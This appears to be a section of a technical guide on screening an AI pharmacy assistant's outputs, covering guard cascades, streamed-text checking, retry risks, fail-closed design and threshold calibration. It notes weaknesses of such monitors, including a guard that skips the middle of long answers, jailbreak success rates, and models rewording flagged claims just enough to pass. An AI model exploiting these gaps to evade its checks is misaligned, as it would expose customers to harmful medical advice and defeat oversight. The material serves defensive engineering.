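5. *Warn* if the script passes every test but a scanner alert remains. Tell the member of staff which line triggered it and why, and let a developer decide if the alert concerns something the request requires.

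## Ordering the checks, screening streamed text and acting on a failure

The pharmacy now has a schema check, several checks for prose and several for code. It also needs a program that sends each output to the right checks, combines their results into one decision and acts on it.

### The pipeline

```python
def screen(task, question, output):
    results = []
    if task == "record":
        results.append(schema_check(output))
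    if all_passed(results):
        prose, code = split(output)   # a record's "advice" field is prose
        if prose: results += run_checks(prose_checks[task], question, prose)
        if code:  results += run_checks(code_checks, question, code)
    action = strictest_action(results)   # "release" only if nothing failed
    log(task, question, output, results, action)
    return carry_out(action, output)
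```

The application usually knows which task it gave the model, and therefore what type of output to expect. If it doesn't, it can try to parse the output as JSON and look for marked code blocks. It shouldn't rely on the model's description of the output, because a prompt injection could change that description.

The schema check runs first because the pipeline can't extract the "advice" field from a record that doesn't parse. `split` sends any command it finds in a sentence to both groups of checks, so the code scanner also receives `sqlite3 pharmacy.db "DELETE FROM access_log"`.

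Each check returns "pass", "flag" or "error", along with the rule and its severity. `strictest_action` then picks the most severe action that any result requires. False positives add up across checks. Five independent checks that each flag 2% of acceptable outputs would together flag almost 10% of them.

The log should record the verdicts and the version of every rule and model, so that staff can reconstruct a decision when a customer complains. The log will contain health questions, so few people should have access to it.

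### Serial and parallel checks

Running checks in parallel makes the user wait only for the slowest one, whereas running them in series adds their delays together. Suppose a harm classifier takes 50 milliseconds, a policy-reading guard 800 and a groundedness check 1,200. In series they take 2,050 milliseconds, and in parallel 1,200. Running them in series saves some computing, because the pipeline can skip the remaining checks once one flags the output, but most outputs pass and need every check.

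Checks on the customer's question can start even earlier. OpenAI's *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023) describes a topic check that runs while the model writes its answer. If the question is off-topic, the program cancels the answer and returns a fixed sentence. The topic check adds no delay if it finishes before the answer does, though any discarded text still costs money. A second check, on the answer itself, starts only when the answer is complete.

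A slow check can also run on just some of the outputs. In a *cascade*, a cheap check passes most outputs and sends the rest to a slow one. If the cheap check takes time c<sub>1</sub>, the slow one takes c<sub>2</sub>, and a fraction *p* of outputs need both, the average delay is

c<sub>1</sub> + p × c<sub>2</sub>

This is less than c<sub>2</sub>, the delay from running only the slow check, whenever p < 1 − c<sub>1</sub>/c<sub>2</sub>. *CT0* (2026) derives this condition for a cybersecurity model. With a 50-millisecond classifier, an 8-second reasoning guard and 10% of outputs going to both, the average delay is 0.85 seconds. But nine in ten customers wait 0.05 seconds and the tenth waits 8.05 seconds, so a team should look at the slowest cases as well as the average.

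Anthropic's figures show how much computing a cascade can save. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first classifiers, which screened every input and output, cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In the later design, a simple formula called a linear probe checks the model's internal activations and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic estimates that this design adds about 1%. Over a month, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. The pharmacy could use this design only if it ran its own model, because commercial providers generally don't expose those activations.

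### What a cheap first check loses

The first check in a cascade limits recall, as a word list does when used as a first filter. If the first check catches 95% of bad outputs and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%.

*WebOverlay* (2026) measured this loss for a system that detects pop-ups on web pages. The researchers put a cheap detector in front of their main model and varied its threshold:

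| Pages sent to the main model | Pop-ups that the cheap detector passed on |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | 100.0% |
| 88.6% | 95.0% |
| 62.6% | 79.0% |
| 46.7% | 69.0% |

Halving the main model's work would have lost about a third of the pop-ups, so they recommend running the main model on every page.

A first check that does well on familiar cases can also do badly on new ones. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested cascades on web attacks of types missing from the training data. The main model alone caught 99% of attacks that try to reach files outside the intended folder. With a small language model called ModernBERT as the first stage, the cascade caught 79% of them, and with a model based on short character sequences it caught 19%. With hand-written rules as the first stage, it caught 97%, but only 29% of attempts to bypass a login.

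Adding a second check improves precision but lowers recall. *Agentic Security* (2026) works through an example in which 5% of cases are bad. A first check that catches 90% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 30% of the good ones has a precision of 14%. Its flags then go to a second check, which catches 85% of the bad cases it receives and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. This raises precision to 57% and lowers recall from 90% to 76.5%. The calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, which is unlikely if both use the same model.

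The pharmacy can limit the loss by sending a wide band of uncertain scores to the slow check. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that this band has to suit the classifier. For a toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 sends on only scores from 0.10 to 0.20. A margin of 0.15 sends on all scores from 0 to 0.30, which included most of the traffic and raised the average delay from 59 to 75 milliseconds. For rules that protect customers from overdoses, the pharmacy should probably skip the cascade and run the slow check every time.

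### Text that appears before it is complete

Chat assistants usually stream their answers, showing each word or group of words as the model produces it. A guard that checks a streamed answer only once it is complete runs too late, because the user may already have read the dangerous part.

Checking unfinished text is difficult because later words can change its meaning. If an answer reads "Many people take ibuprofen alongside warfarin, but this can cause serious bleeding, so don't", a check that runs at the first comma should flag it under Rule 2, although the whole sentence is a good warning. "Leave at least 4 hours between doses" is an acceptable opening, but it becomes a dangerous summary if the text ends without the daily maximum. No check can establish that a required fact is missing until the answer is finished.

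Even a simple pattern can fail on streamed text. Suppose the customer number C204518 arrives in two pieces, "C204" and "518". A program that searches each piece separately finds nothing. The program has to search the accumulated text, and it has to do so before it shows the new piece. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, gives the rule as a short loop:

```
for each new piece:
    add it to the text so far
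    if the text so far breaks a rule: withhold the piece and stop
    otherwise: show the piece
```

The loop withholds only the last piece, so the customer has already seen "C204". Holding back the last few characters solves this for a number of fixed length, but not for a pattern that allows any amount of text between two words. A match at the end of the text may also be temporary, since "C204518" could turn out to be part of a longer product code if the next piece starts with another digit. Frost's program blocks it anyway, because it checks only the text received so far.

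Searching the whole text again each time a piece arrives becomes slow for long answers, so Frost's program stores how far each partial match has got. For 16,384 characters in pieces of 64, this method took 30.2 milliseconds in total, compared with 96.6 for repeated searching. With pieces of 512 characters, repeated searching was faster (12.4 against 29.4 milliseconds). A pharmacy with short answers can use repeated searching, which is simpler.

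For checks on meaning, a team has three main options:

| Method | When the user sees text | What the check can read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | After the model has finished and the check has passed | Everything | The longest wait for the first words |
| Check by sentence | About one sentence behind the model | All sentences so far | A later sentence may add or omit something important |
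| Check by token | Almost immediately | Everything up to the current token | Unstable verdicts, and harmful words may appear before the guard reacts |

A guard that writes out its reasoning is poorly suited to checking every token, because its delay grows with the length of that reasoning (*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, 2026). Some newer systems, such as *PGuard* (2026), reduce the overhead of checking by building the guard onto the model that writes the answer.

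### Checking by sentence

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps each new sentence in a hidden buffer and shows it only after a guard has passed it. While the guard judges the text so far, the assistant's model writes the next sentence.

Because the guard checks each piece while the assistant writes the next, most of the checking adds no delay. Yu and colleagues simulated answers averaging 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces that each took 36 milliseconds to check. Pausing after every piece added 576 milliseconds (16 × 36), but overlapping the checks with the writing added only 36, for the last piece. The delay stays this small as long as the assistant takes longer to write a piece than the guard takes to check it. At 320 tokens per second, the assistant was slightly faster than the guard, and the added delay rose to about 100 milliseconds.

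These figures measure when the answer finishes, but customers also notice when it starts. At 80 tokens per second, a customer would see the first piece after about 0.16 seconds. If the pharmacy held the whole answer, the first words would appear after about 2 seconds.

The researchers trained SentGuard on 62,000 full and partial conversations, with more examples from around the point where an answer turns unsafe. Across five benchmarks, it flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones at some point. The false-positive rate ranged from 4.5% to 15.2% between benchmarks. Without training on partial answers, the share of unsafe answers flagged within two sentences on one benchmark, WildGuardTest, fell from 88.7% to 61.3%.

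SentGuard's training data was split into sentences at punctuation marks. A pharmacy that splits text this way should make sure its software doesn't treat the point in "2.5 ml" as the end of a sentence.

### Predicting where an answer is going

Another approach is to estimate whether an unfinished answer will become harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard called StreamGuard that scores the likely continuations. The paper gives the example of an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". Those words contain no instructions yet, but most continuations would.

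To create training data, the researchers cut answers off at various points and had four models write four continuations each. Qwen3Guard scored all 16 completed answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The training target for the unfinished answer is the average:

v = (1/16) × Σ<sub>m</sub> score(unfinished answer + continuation m)

If 12 of the continuations score 1 and 4 score 0, the target is 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict this number, so it doesn't have to write any continuations at run time. The guards in the study took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision.

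Kavumba and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter version with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard of the same size that looks for the point where an answer has already become unsafe:

| Measure | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on 813 unsafe answers | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Flagged by the end of the first unsafe sentence | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Missed entirely | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Average F1 on six sets of safe and unsafe answers | 81.9% | 80.4% |

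The F1 of 97.5% is misleadingly high because all 813 answers in that test are unsafe. Precision is therefore always 100%, and a guard that flagged every answer would get an F1 of 100%. The bottom row is a fairer measure, and the gain there is 1.5 points.

Prediction also creates a problem for a pharmacy that has to justify its decisions. If StreamGuard stops an answer early, the log may not contain a sentence that breaks a rule, because the assistant never wrote one.

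*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reduces false alarms by adding a second check to a token-level guard. When the guard flags a token, the second check predicts the rest of the answer and reasons about the whole. The system blocks the answer only if both checks classify it as unsafe. On four benchmarks of harmless but sensitive requests to GPT-4o, the system wrongly refused 7.2% on average, compared with 28.7% without the second check. The success rate of jailbreaks hardly changed (12.5% with the second check and 12.0% without). The assistant continues to write while the second check runs, so an application that needs to keep flagged text from the user must hold it back until that check finishes.

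### HaloGuard 2.0

The most informative recent study of token-level checking is *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, November 2026). Its main guard, a small model with 0.8 billion parameters, reads the user's question and the answer so far. After each token *t*, it estimates the probability p<sub>t</sub> that the answer is unsafe.

The guard stops the answer at the first token where

p<sub>t</sub> ≥ 0.975, or both p<sub>t−1</sub> and p<sub>t</sub> ≥ 0.70

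The high threshold lets it stop a very short harmful answer after a single token. The lower one catches answers that drift gradually, and requiring two tokens in a row prevents a brief spike from stopping a good answer:

| Scores of successive tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.98 | Stops at the second token |
| 0.40, 0.72, 0.75 | Stops at the third token |
| 0.72, 0.40, 0.90, 0.30 | Doesn't stop |

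The researchers first trained the guard on 478,532 answers. In each unsafe answer, they labelled the tokens before the harmful part as safe and the rest as unsafe. But 97.8% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well in training by predicting the labels from the question alone.

To test for this, they made 332 matched pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, but one becomes harmful partway through and the other stays safe. The base version got only 13.9% of the pairs right by flagging the harmful answer and not the safe one. It flagged both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. When it flagged a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harmful part began.

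A pharmacy would have the same problem if a customer asked how much paracetamol is fatal. The model might direct the customer to emergency help, or it might state an amount. A guard that checks only the question can't distinguish between these answers, so it either blocks the emergency advice or lets the amount through. The pharmacy can run its own matched-pair test by writing one acceptable and one unacceptable answer to each of 50 questions.

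The finding also affects how to interpret other guards' early-detection scores. In 91% of StreamGuard's 813 unsafe answers, the first sentence is unsafe, so a guard that classified only the question could score very well. SentGuard and StreamGuard have false-positive rates below 5% on XSTest, where many safe answers follow alarming questions, which suggests that they use the answers too. Matched pairs would test this more directly.

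To correct the guard's errors through training, Lenin and colleagues sorted them by cause and had models write 106,043 new answers aimed at the common causes. They paired every safe answer with an unsafe answer to the same question, similar in vocabulary and length. About half of the unsafe answers began with harmless text.

Two failed attempts explain this design. In one, the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding unsafe twins. This halved the false-positive rate, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard started treating whole topics as safe. In the other, different models wrote the safe and unsafe twins. The guard's score on matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its F1 on the benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The guard had probably learned, at least in part, to recognise each model's writing style.

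The researchers trained a copy of the base guard on the new answers, then averaged the two models' parameters with equal weight. The copy alone was better at catching answers that turn harmful partway through, but worse on the benchmarks. In an earlier round, the copy caught 72.6% of such answers and had an F1 of 76.3%, while the averaged model caught 47.6% and had an F1 of 81.0%. They chose averaging, although it catches fewer of the answers that matter most when screening streamed text. They don't report how many matched pairs the released version gets right.

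Across six English benchmarks with 12,347 answers, HaloGuard's average F1 rose from 72.8% for the base version to 83.6% for the released version, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912. The best Qwen3Guard-Stream model scores 81.0% on the same benchmarks. The best Qwen3Guard versions that read the completed answer also score 83.6%, so HaloGuard matches them using much less text.

The gain is probably somewhat smaller on new data. Lenin and colleagues chose the two thresholds on these benchmarks, although a test on held-out halves still gave 83.3%. More importantly, they based the corrective answers partly on the guard's errors on the same six benchmarks. They removed copies and near-copies of the test items, but the corrective answers still targeted the kinds of case in the test.

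On WildGuardTest, the guard still missed 30.1% of harmful answers, slightly more than the base version's 28.7%. It improved on the base version there only by wrongly flagging fewer safe answers, 4.9% instead of 14.1%. SentGuard, which has five times as many parameters, flagged 94.4% of the harmful answers there within six sentences, with a similar false-positive rate. The two teams ran separate tests, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. A multilingual version of HaloGuard missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi.

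The researchers reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of the guard and concluded that 66.6% were genuine, 19.4% came from wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% reflected a difference in policy. (Some errors had two causes.) They judged the cases against their own policy, which may have favoured their guard.

On one H100 graphics processor, the guard takes 23.7 milliseconds to score one token in each of 64 answers at once, and almost as long, 22.2 milliseconds, to score one token in a single answer. Scoring 64 answers together brings the average processor time down to 0.37 milliseconds per token, but each score still takes 23.7 milliseconds to arrive. The guard can therefore keep up with about 42 tokens per second in each answer. A faster assistant would have to slow down or show text that the guard hasn't scored yet.

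By the time the guard stops an answer, the system has already sent any harmful text it contained up to that point. Lenin and colleagues advise operators who can't accept this to hold back a short buffer of text.

### What the pharmacy should stream

All of these guards look for general harms such as violence, crime and self-harm. None of the tests covered doses or drug interactions.

The pharmacy should therefore hold leaflet summaries, scripts and any advice about taking a medicine until every check has finished. These outputs are short, so the customer waits a few seconds, and a message such as "Checking this against the leaflet" can explain the pause. Answers about opening hours or deliveries can stream sentence by sentence, as long as the application stops streaming as soon as a medicine's name appears.

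### What to do with a flagged output

| Action | Example from the pharmacy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Withhold a script that tried to contact an unknown server | The user gets nothing and may look for help somewhere worse |
| Redact | Replace a customer number with "[removed]" | Removing words can change the meaning of the rest |
| Replace with fixed text | "Please ask your vet about medicines for animals." | Someone has to foresee the case and write the text |
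| Regenerate | Have the assistant rewrite a script that breaks Rule 4 | It takes longer, and gives bad outputs more chances to pass |
| Send to a person | A pharmacist answers the warfarin question | It is slow and takes up staff time |

Redaction suits names and numbers that the reader doesn't need, but it is risky for medical text. If the pharmacy deletes the false maximum, "up to twelve in 24 hours", from the paracetamol summary, the summary has no maximum and still breaks Rule 3. The pipeline should run the checks again after any redaction.

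Fixed text works best when it tells the user what to do next. If the assistant has already streamed part of a bad answer, the application should stop the stream, remove the visible text and tell the user not to rely on it.

When an output fails a high-severity rule, the safest action is to send it to a person, but only if that person has time to read it. A check that wrongly flags 2% of 10,000 acceptable answers a day creates 200 unnecessary reviews, and review adds no protection if a tired pharmacist approves the answers without reading them.

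### The hidden cost of regenerating

Regenerating seems harmless, since the pipeline checks every new attempt. But each attempt is also another chance for a bad answer to slip past.

Suppose a question is so hard that 90% of the assistant's answers to it are bad. The check misses 10% of bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. A single attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- A bad answer passes: 0.90 × 0.10 = 9.0%
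- A good answer passes: 0.10 × 0.98 = 9.8%
- The check flags the answer: the remaining 81.2%

If the pipeline makes one attempt and sends flagged answers to a pharmacist, the customer gets a bad answer 9% of the time. If it tries again after every flag, a bad answer can get through on the first attempt, on the second after one flag, on the third after two flags, and so on:

0.09 + 0.812 × 0.09 + 0.812<sup>2</sup> × 0.09 + … = 0.09 / (1 − 0.812) ≈ 0.48

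The customer now gets a bad answer about 48% of the time. A limit on the number of attempts reduces the damage:

| Maximum attempts | Bad answer delivered | Good answer delivered | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 9.8% | 81.2% |
| 2 | 16.3% | 17.8% | 65.9% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 24.2% | 53.5% |
| 5 | 31.0% | 33.7% | 35.3% |
| No limit | 47.9% | 52.1% | 0% |

In every row, about 48% of the delivered answers are bad. Retrying doesn't change that share. It only delivers more of these answers in cases that would otherwise have gone to a pharmacist. On this question, even a single attempt does more harm than good if the harm from a bad answer is more than about 1.09 times the benefit of a good one (0.098 / 0.090).

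Most questions are much easier than this, but hard ones soon account for most of the retries. Suppose 950 of 1,000 questions are easy, with 1% bad answers, and 50 are as hard as the one above. The check flags the first answers to about 27 easy questions and 41 hard ones. On the second attempt, it flags about one of those easy questions and 33 of the hard ones, so almost all third attempts are for hard questions, even though they make up only 5% of the total.

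Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in code. They had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran a more thorough set of tests. Among the programs that passed the standard tests, the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models soon finished the easy tasks and the hard ones remained. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. When the relative harm was greater, it was sometimes best not to try. The models are old, but the argument applies to any check that sometimes passes bad outputs.

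The 48% figure holds only if attempts are independent, so that each new bad answer has a 10% chance of passing. Real errors often repeat. At the other extreme, the check might miss every bad answer to one hard question in ten and catch every bad answer to the other nine. One attempt would still deliver a bad answer 9% of the time, but unlimited retries would raise this only to 9.02%. The true figure depends on how much the errors vary between attempts, which the pharmacy can measure by generating 20 answers to each of its hardest questions and running the check on all of them.

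Improving the check helps more than adjusting the number of retries. If the check missed 1% of bad answers instead of 10%, unlimited retries would deliver a bad answer 8.4% of the time under the original assumption. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines several unreliable checks and gives more weight to the better ones, because the poor ones make a plain average less accurate.

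Changing something between attempts also helps. The pipeline can give the assistant the relevant page of the leaflet, tell it which claim failed or switch to a stronger model. *C-SafeGen* (2026) checks an answer after each claim and can rewrite from the flagged claim onwards, which keeps the text that already passed. However, a model told why a claim failed may reword it just enough to pass. The pharmacy should therefore send a prose answer to a pharmacist the first time a high-severity rule flags it. The code repair loop can allow two attempts because a test shows whether the specific fault is gone.

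### When a check crashes

A check can time out, run out of memory or return something the pipeline can't read. A pipeline *fails open* if it then releases the output, and *fails closed* if it withholds the output. Many programs fail open by accident, because the code looks for the word "flag" and treats everything else as a pass. The pipeline above returns "error" as a separate result to prevent this.

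The pharmacy should fail closed for every high-severity rule, so if the groundedness check is down, customers can have the leaflet instead of a summary. *HydroJEV* (2026), a system that screens water networks for attacks and faults, also fails closed. Its fast first check can dismiss an alarm as harmless, but if that check fails to run, the case always goes to a reviewer. Frost's program has a mode that runs two versions of the pattern search side by side and blocks the text if they disagree. It logs the rule and the position but not the text, to protect the user's privacy.

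Failing open is reasonable for a low-severity rule such as the ban on discussing animals, because a few violations do little harm and failing closed could shut down the assistant whenever the check is down. The pipeline should still log each case and alert someone if errors become frequent.

An output that is too long for a check should also count as an error. HaloGuard was trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer answers, it checks one stretch from the start and one from the end, so it skips the middle of a very long answer. An attacker who knew this could ask for a long answer with the harmful part in the middle.

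If a check crashes, the pipeline can safely rerun it on the same output, but it shouldn't rerun a check that flagged the output. A model acting as judge may give different verdicts on the same text, so repeating the check until it passes has the same flaw as regenerating the answer until one passes.

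## Setting thresholds and measuring what the checks miss

Suppose the pharmacy chain grows until its assistant produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, of which 0.1% are bad. A content check catches 90% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Good | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,880 | 979,120 | 1,000,000 |

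Only about 4% of the flags are correct. On a benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad outputs, the same check would have a precision of 98% and an F1 of 94%.

### Why rare errors make for wrong flags

If π is the share of outputs that are bad, R is the check's recall and F is its false positive rate (the share of good outputs it flags), then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

For half the flags to be right, the two terms in the denominator must be equal. This requires a false positive rate of F = 0.001 × 0.9 / 0.999, or about 0.09%, which is 22 times lower than the check's actual rate. Most benchmarks are too small to show whether a check's rate is that low. A check that wrongly flags none of 1,000 good outputs could still have a false positive rate of 0.3%.

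*HALLMARK* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to models that look for invented citations. If 2% of citations are invented, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer invented citations, but 9.3% of its flags would be right because it raises far fewer false alarms.

The formula works well as long as the check's two error rates stay the same. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector with an average precision of 95.5% on two collections in which most items were real cases. On a third collection, where only 10.5% of items were real cases, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% the formula predicted. But error rates often change on new data. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) tested a model that looks for bad practices in automated build scripts. Its false positive rate rose from 9.5%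 on the main benchmark to 14.9% on outside data, so its precision was 71.7% instead of the predicted 77.9%.

A team can also raise the share of bad outputs among those it checks by checking only the riskier ones. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for fraud detection, where a check might run only before high-value decisions. Suppose 100,000 of the pharmacy's outputs contain dosing advice, including 900 of the 1,000 bad ones. Running the check only on these would catch 810 bad outputs and raise 2,792 flags, 29% of them correct. Compared with checking every output, the pharmacy would catch 90 fewer bad ones but review about 18,000 fewer flags.

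As in the Iris comparison, guards that write out their reasoning can lose much of their recall at low false positive rates. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested such a guard based on Llama 3 8B. By default, it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When at most 1% of safe texts could be flagged, it caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with written reasoning and 40.0% without it. The recall of a similar model for detecting unsupported claims fell from 82.9% to 35.4%. These are small models, but even 1% is 11 times the false positive rate the pharmacy needs.

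### Deriving a threshold from costs

Low precision doesn't by itself make a check useless, because a miss may do far more harm than a wrong block. Let C<sub>miss</sub> be the cost of letting a bad output through and C<sub>block</sub> the cost of blocking a good one. If an output has probability *p* of being bad, passing it costs p × C<sub>miss</sub> on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × C<sub>block</sub>. Blocking is cheaper when

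p > C<sub>block</sub> / (C<sub>block</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>)

If a missed overdose is 50 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The pharmacy should then flag an output even if it is 97% likely to be fine. For the rule against discussing animals, a miss might be only half as bad as a wrong block, which puts the threshold at 67%.

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a wrong block, the check in the first table is worth running. Without the check, the 1,000 bad outputs would do as much harm as 50,000 wrong blocks. The check cuts this by about half, to the equivalent of 24,980 wrong blocks (100 misses × 50, plus 19,980 wrong blocks). It would do more harm than good only if a miss did less than about 22 times as much harm as a wrong block (19,980 wrong blocks / 900 bad outputs caught).

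The pharmacy may still improve on this, because the rule applies to each output separately. Suppose only 20 of the 5,000 lowest-scoring flagged outputs are bad, or 0.4%. This is below 2%, so the pharmacy should raise its threshold and let all 5,000 through.

The formula also assigns no cost to a correct flag and the same cost to every wrong block. If a pharmacist has to read every flagged output, the cost of that reading belongs in the numerator, which raises the threshold. At one minute each, reading 20,880 flagged outputs a day would take 348 hours, the daily work of more than 40 full-time pharmacists. A chain with fewer reviewers would have to raise the threshold or accept careless reviews.

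### Does a score of 0.02 mean 2%?

The cost rule works only if the check's scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 2% of outputs scored 0.02 are bad, and likewise for every other score.

To test this, a team groups labelled outputs by the check's confidence in its verdict, then compares the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

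ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub> / N) × |correct<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of outputs in group *b* and N is the total. With these invented figures for 1,000 outputs, the ECE is 8%:

| Average confidence | Outputs | Correct verdicts | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 700 | 85% | 10 points | 7.0% |
| 75% | 200 | 70% | 5 points | 1.0% |
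| 55% | 100 | 55% | 0 points | 0.0% |

As with accuracy, a useless check can score well on ECE when bad outputs are rare. On the pharmacy's traffic, a check that calls every output safe with full confidence has an ECE of 0.1%. The pharmacy should therefore look mainly at the groups around its threshold.

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found most of them overconfident. The lowest average expected calibration error was 11.4% for models' answers and 14.4% for users' prompts.

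Newer guards are better calibrated, but not uniformly. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ECE of 8.8% for its own guard, LLaDA-Guard, and 13.8% for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard was slightly better than LLaDA-Guard at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, but it made more errors with over 90% confidence. Temperature scaling, a simple correction, reduced the ECE of the guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* from 4.3% to 1.5%.

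Temperature scaling divides the guard's raw score *s* by a number T before converting it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s/T</sup>)

The team chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled outputs. A T above 1 moves overconfident probabilities towards 50%. The order of the outputs stays the same, so the correction can't improve recall at a given false positive rate. It also does little for reasoning guards, whose scores are mostly near 0 or 1.

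A second correction is needed if the share of bad outputs differs between the labelled set and live traffic. LLaDA-Guard, for example, calculates its probabilities as if safe and unsafe texts were equally common. Suppose the pharmacy's guard is perfectly calibrated on a set with equal numbers of good and bad outputs. Live traffic has 999 good outputs for every bad one, so the odds that an output is bad are 999 times lower than its score implies. To reach live odds of 1 to 50, an output needs odds of about 20 to 1 on the balanced set, which is a score of 0.95. Setting the guard's threshold at 0.02 would flag far too many good outputs.

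A team that only needs to limit wrong flags can do so without probabilities. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a system for detecting phishing, compares each new item's score with the scores of items known to be legitimate. The pharmacy could score 10,000 good outputs and set the threshold so that only ten of them exceed it, for a false positive rate of about 0.1%. This requires no examples of bad outputs, but it doesn't measure how many of them the check misses.

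The good outputs have to come from the pharmacy's own traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors, setting each one's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. With its threshold set this way, one detector flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model it was protecting.

### Estimating misses when almost everything passes

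Staff find a check's wrong flags when they review the flagged outputs, but nobody reviews the 979,120 outputs that pass. The pharmacy has to sample those to measure what the check misses.

Suppose staff read 3,000 randomly chosen outputs that passed the checks and find no bad ones. If a share *q* of all passed outputs were bad, the chance of this result would be (1 − *q*)<sup>3000</sup>. The chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the share of passed outputs that are bad. When a sample contains no bad outputs, dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this bound. If staff had found one bad output, the bound would be about 0.16%.

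The bound holds only if the team fixes its threshold before looking at the sample. If the team tries several thresholds and keeps the one that gives the best result, the bound is too low. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which selects thresholds for image classifiers, fixes its list of candidates in advance and calculates bounds that hold for all of them at once.

A clean sample of 3,000 shows very little here. An upper bound of 0.1% allows for 979 bad outputs a day among those that passed. Since the assistant produces only about 1,000 bad outputs a day, the result is barely evidence that the check catches anything. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the actual rate in the example, staff would have to read about 30,000 outputs without finding a bad one.

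They can use their time better by reading more of the outputs that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likelier. They then have to weight the results, because each output they read from a large group stands for many others:

| Score | Passed outputs | Read by staff | Bad ones found | Outputs each one stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 9,120 | 1,000 | 8 | 9.12 | 73 |
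| Low | 970,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 485 | 0 |

The estimate is 73 misses a day. Without the weights, 8 bad outputs in 3,000 would give an estimate of about 2,600. If the check caught 900 bad outputs and missed 73, its recall would be about 92%.

But that figure depends on the low-scoring group containing no misses, and the sample can't establish this. The upper bound on the miss rate in that group is 0.15%, or about 1,450 outputs a day, which would put recall at only 37%. Guard models make confident errors often enough that the pharmacy should also search this group in other ways, such as following up complaints. It could also run a stronger model on a few thousand low-scoring outputs and have a pharmacist read those it flags.

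A tempting alternative is to calculate the number of bad outputs from the flag rate. The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published the standard formula in 1978:

π = (flag rate − F) / (R − F)

In the first table, the flag rate is 2.088%, and the formula correctly returns 0.1%. But if the pharmacy believed F was 1.9% instead of 2%, the answer would be 0.21%, and if it believed F was 2.1%, the answer would be negative. The method is therefore almost useless when bad outputs are much rarer than false positives.

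Correcting the share of cases a check flags, to estimate the true share of defective cases, can still be helpful when the check misses many defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model that judged conversations with transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the types of defect. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the corrected share is between 29% and 56%, depending on the judge's false positive rate. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so there was no flagged share to correct.

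### What a second check adds

At the pharmacy's new scale, the five independent checks described earlier, each with a 2% false positive rate, would together wrongly flag about 96,000 good outputs a day (9.6% of them). Even if the checks caught every bad output, only 1% of the flags would be correct. If the checks all flagged the same good outputs, the combined false positive rate would stay at 2%.

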